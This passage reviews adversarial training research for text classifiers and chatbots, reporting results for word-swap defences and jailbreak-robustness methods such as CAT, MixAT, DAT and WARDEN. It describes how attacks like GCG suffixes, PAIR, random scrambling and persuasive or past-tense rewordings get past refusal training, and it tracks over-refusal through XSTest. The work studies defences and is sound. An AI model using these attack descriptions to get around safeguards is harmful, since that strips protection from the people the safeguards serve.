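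Yoo and Qi limit the attack tightly. They consider 20 replacements for each word, change at most 10% of the words, require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original, and set high similarity thresholds, following Morris and colleagues. They allow 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 during evaluation.

The training loop is as follows:

1. Train the model for one epoch on unaltered texts.
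2. Shuffle the training set and attack the current model until the number of adversarial examples equals 20% of the training set. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one epoch on the unaltered texts and the adversarial examples together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with new examples each time.

The model minimises the sum of the two losses, with equal weight on each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)\big]$$

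where $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the example that the attack produces against the current weights. Making more examples did not help. On IMDB, Yoo and Qi varied the share from 0 to 100% of the training set and got the most robust model at 20%.

### What A2T achieved

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three runs each, and attacked 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, with normal training first and A2T training second. Of the attacks listed, A2T training used only the first.

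| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7% | 20.9 → 13.2% | 25.4 → 11.5% | 53.3 → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0% | 91.6 → 90.6% | 55.9 → 57.9% | 97.5 → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7% | 52.6 → 51.5% | 37.8 → 34.4% | 76.7 → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9% | 82.1 → 80.4% | 67.9 → 65.4% | 98.5 → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5% | 81.6 → 73.2% | 40.3 → 26.4% | 92.1 → 89.1% |

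The improvement is large on all four datasets against the attack used in training, but against the other attacks it is substantial only on IMDB and, for PSO, on Yelp. TextFooler, PWWS and BAE succeed nearly as often as before on the remaining datasets, and TextFooler succeeds slightly more often on Yelp. As Yoo and Qi emphasise, A2T training usually lowers the success rates of attacks that draw their synonyms from other sources, but many of the reductions are only one to three percentage points, too small to matter much to a defender.

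Some of the benefit of adversarial training on IMDB may come from more varied data, whether adversarial or not. Back-translation and SSMBA, two standard ways of generating extra training texts without an attack, cut A2T's success rate there from 42.9% to 33.1% and 29.5%, respectively. Both had much less effect on the other datasets, and SSMBA slightly increased A2T's success rate on Rotten Tomatoes.

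Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on adversarial examples that had fooled the normally trained one. On IMDB, it classified 94% of TextFooler's old examples correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, 66.0% of the attacks succeeded. On Rotten Tomatoes, it classified 58% of the old examples correctly, while 90.6% of the direct attacks succeeded. Testing only on the old examples would have made the model look far more robust than it was.

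Adversarial training hardly changed clean accuracy. BERT's accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB, from 85.40% to 85.61% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 96.34% to 96.68% on Yelp, and fell from 90.29% to 90.16% on SNLI. The results for RoBERTa were similar. Accuracy on a dataset not used in training improved in six of eight cases, but BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost more than two points on Yelp.

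A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T, replaces words with BERT's suggestions for a masked word. Training with it lowered clean accuracy for both models on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Yoo and Qi think this is because words that fit the context often change the meaning. This is better evidence that bad examples do harm than the TFAdjusted experiment, because the two versions of A2T aim for the same number of examples. The biggest losses were on SNLI, where changing a single word can easily change the correct answer. But Yoo and Qi didn't ask people to check the labels, so their explanation is an inference.

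They also suggest that invalid examples explain why RoBERTa was usually the harder model for A2T to fool but the easier one for A2T-MLM. RoBERTa is the better classifier, so it may be more likely to change its prediction when a replacement changes the right answer, and the attack then counts as successful.

### Matching the importance of swapped words

Adversarial training rewards correct predictions regardless of which words the model bases them on. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) give the example of a model that classifies a film review correctly because of the word "clever" but classifies the altered version correctly because of the neutral word "cinema". An attacker could easily exploit the model's reliance on a neutral word.

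FLAT learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word in the vocabulary, which determines how much of the word reaches the classifier. Training adds a penalty for each word and its substitute, equal to the difference between their scores. If "fantastic" is important, the penalty pushes its substitute "marvelous" to become important too.

Chen and Ji compared FLAT with ordinary adversarial training. In both cases, they repeated the attack and the training three to five times, always attacking the latest model. With TextFooler as the attack, BERT's after-attack accuracy was:

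| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (single-sentence film reviews) | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| IMDB | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| AG News | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| TREC (types of question) | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

FLAT did better than ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets, and BERT's clean accuracy was also higher on each. FLAT also did better against six attacks not used in training, though often not by much. Against BAE on SST-2, for example, BERT's accuracy was 36.7% with adversarial training and 37.6% with FLAT. Even with FLAT, TextFooler succeeded on about 86% of the SST-2 reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

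### Covering every combination of synonyms

Another approach is to train on a continuous region that contains every allowed text, instead of searching for single examples. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC).

Take a word and its listed substitutes, and draw the smallest convex shape around their embeddings. With two substitutes, this is a triangle with the three words at its corners. Any point in the shape is a weighted average of the corners:

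$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

where $s_{i1}, s_{i2}, \ldots$ are the word itself and its substitutes, and $v$ gives their embeddings. Choosing one point per word gives a blended version of the whole text. Every real combination of substitutes is among these blends, with one weight set to 1 and the rest to 0 for each word. The worst loss in the region is therefore at least as high as the worst loss on any real combination.

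Because the weights can vary continuously, ASCC can use gradients to search for a blend that shifts the classifier's prediction, taking ten steps for each batch. It then updates the classifier and the embeddings to keep the prediction for the blend close to the prediction for the original text.

Blends such as one third of each synonym don't match any real text. ASCC therefore discourages them by subtracting a multiple of the weights' entropy from the quantity that the search maximises:

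$$H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \ln w_{ij}$$

Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, so an entropy penalty pushes the search toward points near a real word. A CNN trained on IMDB using ASCC with the penalty had an accuracy of 75.7% under the PWWS attack, compared with 61.6% when trained without it.

Dong and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

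| Model and training | Clean accuracy | After GeneticAttack | After PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| LSTM, ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| CNN, normal | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| CNN, ASCC | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| BERT, normal | 92.2% | 16.4% | – |
| BERT, ASCC | 77.5% | 70.2% | – |

These after-attack accuracies are far higher than any in the TextFooler trials, but the tests aren't comparable because the attacks here could use only the substitutes that ASCC had trained on. Clean accuracy also fell much more than it did with A2T, by about 6 points for the small networks and nearly 15 for BERT. With ASCC training, the larger model, BERT, lost its advantage and was less accurate than the LSTM both with and without an attack.

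Most of the robustness seems to come from the embeddings. Dong and colleagues trained a new LSTM normally on top of frozen ASCC embeddings, and its accuracy under GeneticAttack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% using standard GloVe embeddings. This may be because ASCC moves the listed substitutes so close together that the rest of the network processes them almost identically.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of region but starts from random points in it, then moves them towards higher loss. Its method, DNE, also draws random points when classifying a new text and averages the model's predictions over them. An attacker may already have replaced a word in that text, in which case the points lie around the replacement instead of the original. DNE's training region therefore includes the substitutes'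 own substitutes, with less than half the weight.

Longer chains of this kind soon lead to words that aren't synonyms. When Jia and colleagues put every word in the same group as its neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Proving a bound

ASCC and DNE search their regions, so they can miss the worst point. Jia and colleagues instead use interval bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the loss over all combinations of listed substitutes.

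For each coordinate of a word's embedding, the method records the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box around the embeddings. The method then calculates lower and upper limits for each number in the network, layer by layer, up to the final output. If even the worst output within those limits gives the correct label, no allowed combination of substitutions can make the model misclassify the text.

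Suppose a classifier scores a one-word text as $2a - b$, where $(a, b)$ is the word's embedding, and calls the text positive if the score is above zero. The word is at $(0.8, 0.3)$ and its only substitute is at $(0.5, 0.1)$, so their scores are 1.3 and 0.9. The box allows $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and $b$ from 0.1 to 0.3, so the lowest possible score is $2(0.5) - 0.3 = 0.7$ and the highest is $2(0.8) - 0.1 = 1.5$. Since 0.7 is above zero, this proves that the substitution can't change the label. But the range is wider than it needs to be, because both extremes come from points that combine one word's $a$ with the other's $b$, and each further layer can widen it more.

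For training, Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and its upper bound $u$:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\, u(\theta, x, y)$$

They start with small boxes and a low $\kappa$ and gradually increase both. They also train a layer that rearranges the embeddings so that the boxes fit more tightly. Without this layer, they could not prove robustness for more than 52.2% of the IMDB reviews in their development set.

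An attack gives an upper limit on the model's true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. The proof gives a lower limit:

| Training | IMDB (CNN), proved | IMDB (CNN), after GeneticAttack | SNLI (bag of words), proved | SNLI (bag of words), after GeneticAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| With random substitutions | 0.3% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 68.5% |
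| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors and ignores their order. With interval bounds, the true figure for IMDB must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. For the CNN trained on random substitutions, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. Each epoch took two to four times as long as normal, which is still fast compared with running attacks. Checking 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while GeneticAttack needed more than three hours. The training was especially good at preventing errors that build up over many word swaps. Against the CNN trained this way, GeneticAttack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

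Larger models are a problem because the ranges widen with depth. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges become too wide to use on BERT, and many current language models are deeper still. The same paper introduces a different method, CISS, with a proven accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. An older alternative, SAFER, gained some robustness only by reducing clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

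### The limits of the synonym list

Such a proof covers only the substitutes on the list. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, classifies DNE, SAFER and the interval methods as depending on such a list. Jia and colleagues took their list from GeneticAttack. It contains up to eight neighbours per word from the embedding table that TextFooler also uses. For testing, they removed any neighbours that a language model scored as implausible in context.

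Even a slightly different list of substitutes can change a model's accuracy under attack. Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without the language-model filter on a CNN trained with interval bounds, and the CNN's accuracy fell to 69.5%. It could fall below the 74.2% minimum that Jia and colleagues had proved because PWWS could use substitutes that the proof didn't cover.

About half of the vocabulary, 24,389 words, has no listed substitutes, so the proof doesn't apply if an attacker replaces one of those words. It also doesn't cover typos, added or deleted words, or paraphrases. Jia and colleagues say that interval bounds could in principle handle typos, but that typos would produce more variants of each word.

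The list also contains words that it shouldn't. Chiang and Lee found that few neighbours in this embedding table are synonyms in the right sense. A model trained to treat them all alike has to ignore some differences in meaning, which may partly explain the lower clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues' CNN reached only 86% on its own training reviews, less than the normally trained CNN achieved on unseen reviews, and making the network wider or deeper didn't help. They suggest that the substitutions may add too much noise, or that tighter bounds or better optimisation might close the gap. If the list is the cause, adding words to cover more attacks could lower clean accuracy further unless they are better synonyms than the existing ones.

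## Adversarial training in embedding space, from classifiers to large language models

Embedding-space training shifts the vectors that represent the words in the direction that most raises the model's loss, then trains the model on the shifted vectors. Unlike training on substituted words, it doesn't need a list of synonyms or an attack that searches for them. Researchers first used it on classifiers and now use it on chatbots, mainly because it takes much less computation than searching for real text.

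### From a gradient to a training example

ASCC and DNE also move through embedding space, but they tie the movement to a word's listed substitutes. The simpler method limits only the distance. For each batch of training texts, it works as follows:

1. Look up the embedding of every token.
2. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings, starting from zero or a small random value.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and take a step of length $\alpha$ along it.
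4. If $\delta$ is now longer than a limit $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times, then update the model's weights to lower the loss at the perturbed embeddings.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the shrinking.

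The earlier toy classifier scores a one-word text at $(a, b)$ as $2a - b$. A positive word at $(0.8, 0.3)$ scores 1.3, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.79 and a loss of 0.24. The score falls fastest in the direction $(-2, 1)$. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the worst point is about $(0.53, 0.43)$, where the score is 0.63, the probability 0.65 and the loss 0.43. The weight update then uses this point with the label "positive". One step finds the worst point here because the classifier is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so several short steps usually work better than one long one.

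The backward pass that computes the weights' gradients can also compute the gradient for the embeddings, so each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The method doesn't need to try candidate words or load a sentence encoder.

But there is probably no word at $(0.53, 0.43)$, since almost all points between real embeddings match no text. The usual limits on perturbation size are also small. If all embeddings have length 1, a word within a distance of 0.1 must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to the original. Even the strict threshold of 0.9 that Morris and colleagues set for synonyms allows a distance of 0.45. A perturbation of 0.1 therefore never reaches a typical synonym, so any protection against word swaps has to come from the model behaving more smoothly in general.

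### Regularisation before defence

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) brought adversarial training to text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They proposed it only as regularisation, a way to stop a model from overfitting its training data. They said it was not meant as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

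They took a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. Because the model could make any perturbation of fixed length insignificant by learning very large embeddings, they rescaled the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

On IMDB reviews, this lowered an LSTM's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%, or about 295 fewer mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. Random noise of a similar size lowered it only to 7.20%. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so noise hardly raises the loss.

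A variant, virtual adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output, then trains the model to keep its output the same under that perturbation. This needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could add 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and the error rate fell to 5.91%. On short film reviews, the variant raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%.

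Training also changed the embeddings. It moved "bad" from among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" to 19th. A model can't easily resist small shifts in the embeddings if two words with opposite meanings lie close together, so training pushes them apart.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) made the multi-step version more efficient. Ordinary multi-step training uses the intermediate steps only to find the final perturbation. FreeLB also collects the gradient for the weights at every step, with almost no extra computation, and updates the weights once with the average. With three steps, the model in effect trains on a batch three times as large, which contains each text under three different perturbations.

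FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues chose to alter embeddings rather than text partly because they saw no reliable way to build altered texts that keep their labels without human checks. They also measured robustness in embedding space, as the largest rise in loss near each input. FreeLB reduced the typical rise by about 40% to 77% on three tasks. They didn't attack the models with altered text, so these results don't show whether FreeLB would stop an attack like TextFooler.

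### The 2022 comparison

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared embedding-space training with training on altered texts. They trained BERT on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews in eight ways and attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

Two of the methods perturb inputs in embedding space. PGD-AT trains the model to give the correct label for the perturbed input, while LDS trains it to give the same output for the perturbed input as for the original. Three other methods train on texts altered by A2T, A2T-MLM or BERT-ATTACK, and two add new training texts without using an attack.

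| Training | Mean attack success, IMDB | Mean attack success, Rotten Tomatoes | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, Rotten Tomatoes | Minutes to train, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.49% | 85.27% | 79.0 |
| SSMBA (extra texts) | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.49% | 85.24% | 112.8 |
| Back-translation (extra texts) | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.44% | 84.96% | 210.5 |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.59% | 83.58% | 1,600.5 |
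| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.70% | 83.90% | 1,494.3 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.63% | 84.61% | 1,495.2 |
| LDS (embeddings) | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.24% | 86.49% | 163.4 |
| PGD-AT (embeddings) | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.80% | 86.59% | 158.2 |

Training on altered texts made BERT more robust but less accurate. PGD-AT made it more accurate on both datasets, and also on Yelp reviews, which BERT hadn't been trained on. But PGD-AT barely improved robustness on Rotten Tomatoes and, averaged across attacks, slightly worsened it on IMDB. On IMDB, it cut A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%.

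Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the altered texts lowered accuracy because some no longer matched their labels. Yoo and Qi explained the drop in accuracy with A2T-MLM the same way. Although back-translation involves no attack, it produced the most robust model on IMDB and nearly the most robust on Rotten Tomatoes.

The case against embedding-space training is weaker than the table suggests, because Altinisik and colleagues limited the perturbation to a length of 0.003. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, got a very different result with FreeLB++. This version comes from the 2021 benchmark of defences, which found that FreeLB protects better with no limit on the perturbation's size. They attacked BERT with TextFooler under constraints meant to keep the examples' quality high:

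| After-attack accuracy | Normal training | FreeLB++ | MAWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (single-sentence film reviews) | 19.9% | 33.8% | 41.5% |
| AG News | 23.9% | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| IMDB | 26.9% | 48.2% | 58.4% |

MAWP, their own method, perturbs the model's weights as well as the embeddings during training. Clean accuracy on IMDB rose from 92.1% to 93.3% with FreeLB++ and 93.2% with MAWP. Without the quality constraints, FreeLB++ helped much less, raising after-attack accuracy on IMDB from 8.5% to 15.8%.

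Embedding-space training can therefore protect against word swaps. The two studies most likely disagree because they use perturbations of different sizes, though their attack settings also differ. Both find that the training reduces clean accuracy little or not at all on these tasks, but the loss is larger for chatbots.

### Training a chatbot to refuse

A chatbot has no class label to preserve, so its developers have to specify how it should respond to a perturbed input. Mazeika and colleagues did this in R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make a chatbot resist a range of attacks. For each harmful request $x$, the training data contain a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. They used GCG to find suffixes that make $\hat y$ more likely, then trained the model to refuse despite these suffixes.

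Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept R2D2's loss and replaced the suffixes with embedding-space perturbations. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten steps to find a perturbation that makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f(\hat y \mid x + \delta_t)\big)$$

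Here $f$ gives the model's probability for an answer. Each token's vector may move by only 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. CAT then updates the weights to minimise

$$\underbrace{-\log f(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The "toward" term makes the refusal more likely, and the "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely. The utility term uses ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ to preserve normal behaviour, because the model may otherwise learn to refuse everything.

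The away term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely harmful answer even less likely. Cutting that answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, as much as raising the refusal's probability from 1% to 100%. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to stop training from over-optimising either term.

They also tried a version without ordinary conversations, called CAPO. Let $f_0$ be the model before training. CAPO measures how far training has moved the model from harmful answers towards refusals,

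$$h = \log\frac{f(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y \mid x)}$$

and pulls $h$ towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. Once $h$ reaches the target there is nothing to gain by going further, so the model stays closer to its original behaviour.

R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one adversarial example, and CAT needs 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses at least 299 times as many passes as either new method. Yet PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% against the one trained with CAT. PAIR remained effective against CAT-trained versions of two other models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B.

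Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no attack didn't make the model more robust, so the perturbations seem to matter. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding perturbations and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this from only about four models, so it is weak evidence that robustness to embedding perturbations predicts robustness to GCG.

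### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations of hidden layers instead of the token embeddings. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024, with perturbations chosen only to raise the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues later chose perturbations that elicit particular harmful answers, as CAT does. LAT is attractive because developers needn't know which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

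Independent tests have given mixed results. *MixAT* (2025) retrained Zephyr-7B with two versions of LAT. One left the model able to answer harmless requests, but at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of harmful ones. The other cut that figure to 52.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A LAT version of Llama3-8B released by others did much better than the one trained for *MixAT*, so the outcome may depend heavily on the training settings.

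### Starting from real prompts

CAT searches around the original wording of each harmful request. A persuasive rewording of the same request may lie far outside that region, so the model may never learn to refuse it. *MixAT* moves the search. For half of the training batches, it first replaces each request with a rewording from a language model, using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then looks for the worst perturbation around the rewording:

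$$N(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings. The other half of the batches start from the plain request.

The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of attack. They counted a model as failing on a request if any attack succeeded, which is stricter than averaging over the attacks. They also measured compliance on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too much.

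| Training | Llama3-8B, any attack succeeds | Llama3-8B, XSTest compliance | Qwen2.5-14B, any attack succeeds | Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| LAT (retrained) | 67.5% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| LAT (released model) | 40.0% | 63.6% | – | – |
| Rewordings only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
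| CAT and rewordings in separate batches | 37.5% | 32.8% | – | – |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 15.0% | 47.6% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

CAT stops most suffixes but few rewordings, while training on rewordings is weak against suffixes. Using both in separate batches helps a lot. Perturbing the rewordings themselves appears to help further, but the difference between 37.5% and 25.0% is only five of the 40 requests.

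As with word swaps, adversarial training works better when the examples are generated against the current model. When the researchers instead generated them all against the original model before training began, the share of broken requests on Llama3-8B rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

MixAT's remaining weakness was GCG, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests against Llama3-8B. Using GCG suffixes for a tenth of the training examples cut this to 2.5%, but increased training time from 1 hour and 40 minutes to 12 hours and 50 minutes.

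### Covering the distribution of prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods concentrate on stronger attacks and neglect the coverage of the training data. Training should minimise $R_{\text{pop}}$, the average worst-case loss over the whole distribution $q$ of prompts and responses that people might produce, but in practice it averages over a small fixed dataset. It can fail because it doesn't find the worst perturbation near each training prompt, or because the prompts cover too little of $q$. Better attacks fix only the first failure. A harmful request put into the past tense or translated into another language can get past a model that resists optimised suffixes, because none of the training prompts were close to it.

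Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), is meant to fix both. It starts from about 100 harmful behaviours and a harmful answer for each. A diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B, then fills in prompts that could have led to each answer.

For each behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful answers. They ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They dropped CAT's cut-offs and replaced its utility term with a penalty for departing from the original model's output on ordinary conversations. They also effectively removed the limit $\epsilon$, so only the number of steps (20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B) constrained the perturbation. They made the same changes to their CAT baseline.

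They offer a theoretical justification too. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of $\eta$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The risk on the diffusion prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$, then satisfies

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\eta$$

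The proof is sound, but it establishes little about the trained models. Nobody has measured $\eta$, and the bound is useless if $\eta$ is near 1. The away term is unbounded unless training clips it. The theorem also doesn't account for the change in distribution from keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000.

### What happened to Llama3-8B

The evaluation used 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N's random scrambling, the plain request sampled 1,000 times, and 1,024 prompts from the diffusion model. These are the success rates, with compliance on XSTest in the last column:

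| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
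| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Circuit Breakers, a different kind of defence, redirects a model's internal representations of harmful output. Its XSTest score isn't comparable with the others because its training data include XSTest.

At least one attack succeeded on 88% of behaviours after CAT, 77% after MixAT and 36% after DAT. The ranking was the same on Qwen2.5-14B, at 93%, 75% and 18%. After DAT, Llama3-8B's scores on exam-style benchmarks hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-14B's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

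Nearly all of DAT's gain on Llama3-8B comes from one attack, the diffusion prompts, which break CAT and MixAT. Against the other four attacks, DAT did about as well as CAT, slightly worse on GCG and slightly better on PAIR. The same method produced the diffusion prompts and DAT's training data, which gave DAT an advantage. The training and test behaviours were different, so DAT didn't simply memorise the test. But MixAT might look much better if the strongest attack in the evaluation resembled the persuasive rewordings it was trained on.

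This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the MixAT results, where attacks broke the version with GCG suffixes on only 15% of requests. The attacks here other than the diffusion prompts could have broken it on at most 10%. The XSTest figures in the two studies aren't comparable either, since the same undefended Llama3-8B scored 98.0% in one and 66.0% in the other.

### Natural prompts or effective ones

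The ablations show that DAT needs both parts. Without the perturbations, the model resisted diffusion prompts better (23%, compared with 32% for full DAT) but had little resistance to random scrambling (88%). With perturbations around only the original prompts, as in CAT, the result was the reverse.

Using more prompts per behaviour also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at about 40%. This supports the argument about coverage, since the model learned something from each new prompt that it hadn't learned from the others.

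Hu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the training prompts must be data-specific, meaning likely to lead to harmful text in natural language and not just in one model. They compared training on the best 16 of the 1,000 prompts with training on the worst 16. At equal compliance, the model trained on the best prompts resisted diffusion prompts on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the model trained on the worst. Training on even one good prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

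But they ranked the prompts by how likely the target model was to give the harmful answer. The lowest-ranked prompts failed even against the undefended model, so training on them had little to correct. The comparison shows that effective prompts make better training data than ineffective ones. It doesn't compare natural prompts with model-specific ones, because a GCG suffix that works would also rank highly.

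MixAT's result doesn't settle the question either. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails against diffusion prompts because it trains on model-specific attacks, but only a tenth of its examples are GCG suffixes, and nearly half are fluent rewordings. Fluency alone evidently isn't enough, and variety or similarity to the test prompts may matter more. A direct test would be to train one model on each of two sets of prompts that are equally effective and varied but differ in how natural they are, then attack both models with prompts from a third source.

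### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over their training examples, so a few examples that still break the model can get lost among many that don't. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which leaves the attack alone and changes the averaging. It minimises the highest expected loss that any reweighting of the examples could produce, as long as the new weights stay within a distance $r$ of equal weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The problem simplifies to minimising

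$$\lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

over both the model's weights and $\lambda \ge 0$, where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability.

The gradient of this expression gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 2 and 4. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10, their weights are nearly equal, at 29%, 32% and 39%. If $\lambda+\kappa$ is 1, the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%, so most of the weight goes to the hardest example.

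WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or solves for the best value at every step. The table shows the average success rate over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks. The percentages in brackets are compliance rates on 40 simple harmless requests.

| Model and base method | Base method | WARDEN, $\lambda$ learned | WARDEN, $\lambda$ solved for |
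|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% (100%) | 5.6% (95%) | 5.8% (95%) |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% (97.5%) | 38.6% (95%) | 20.6% (95%) |
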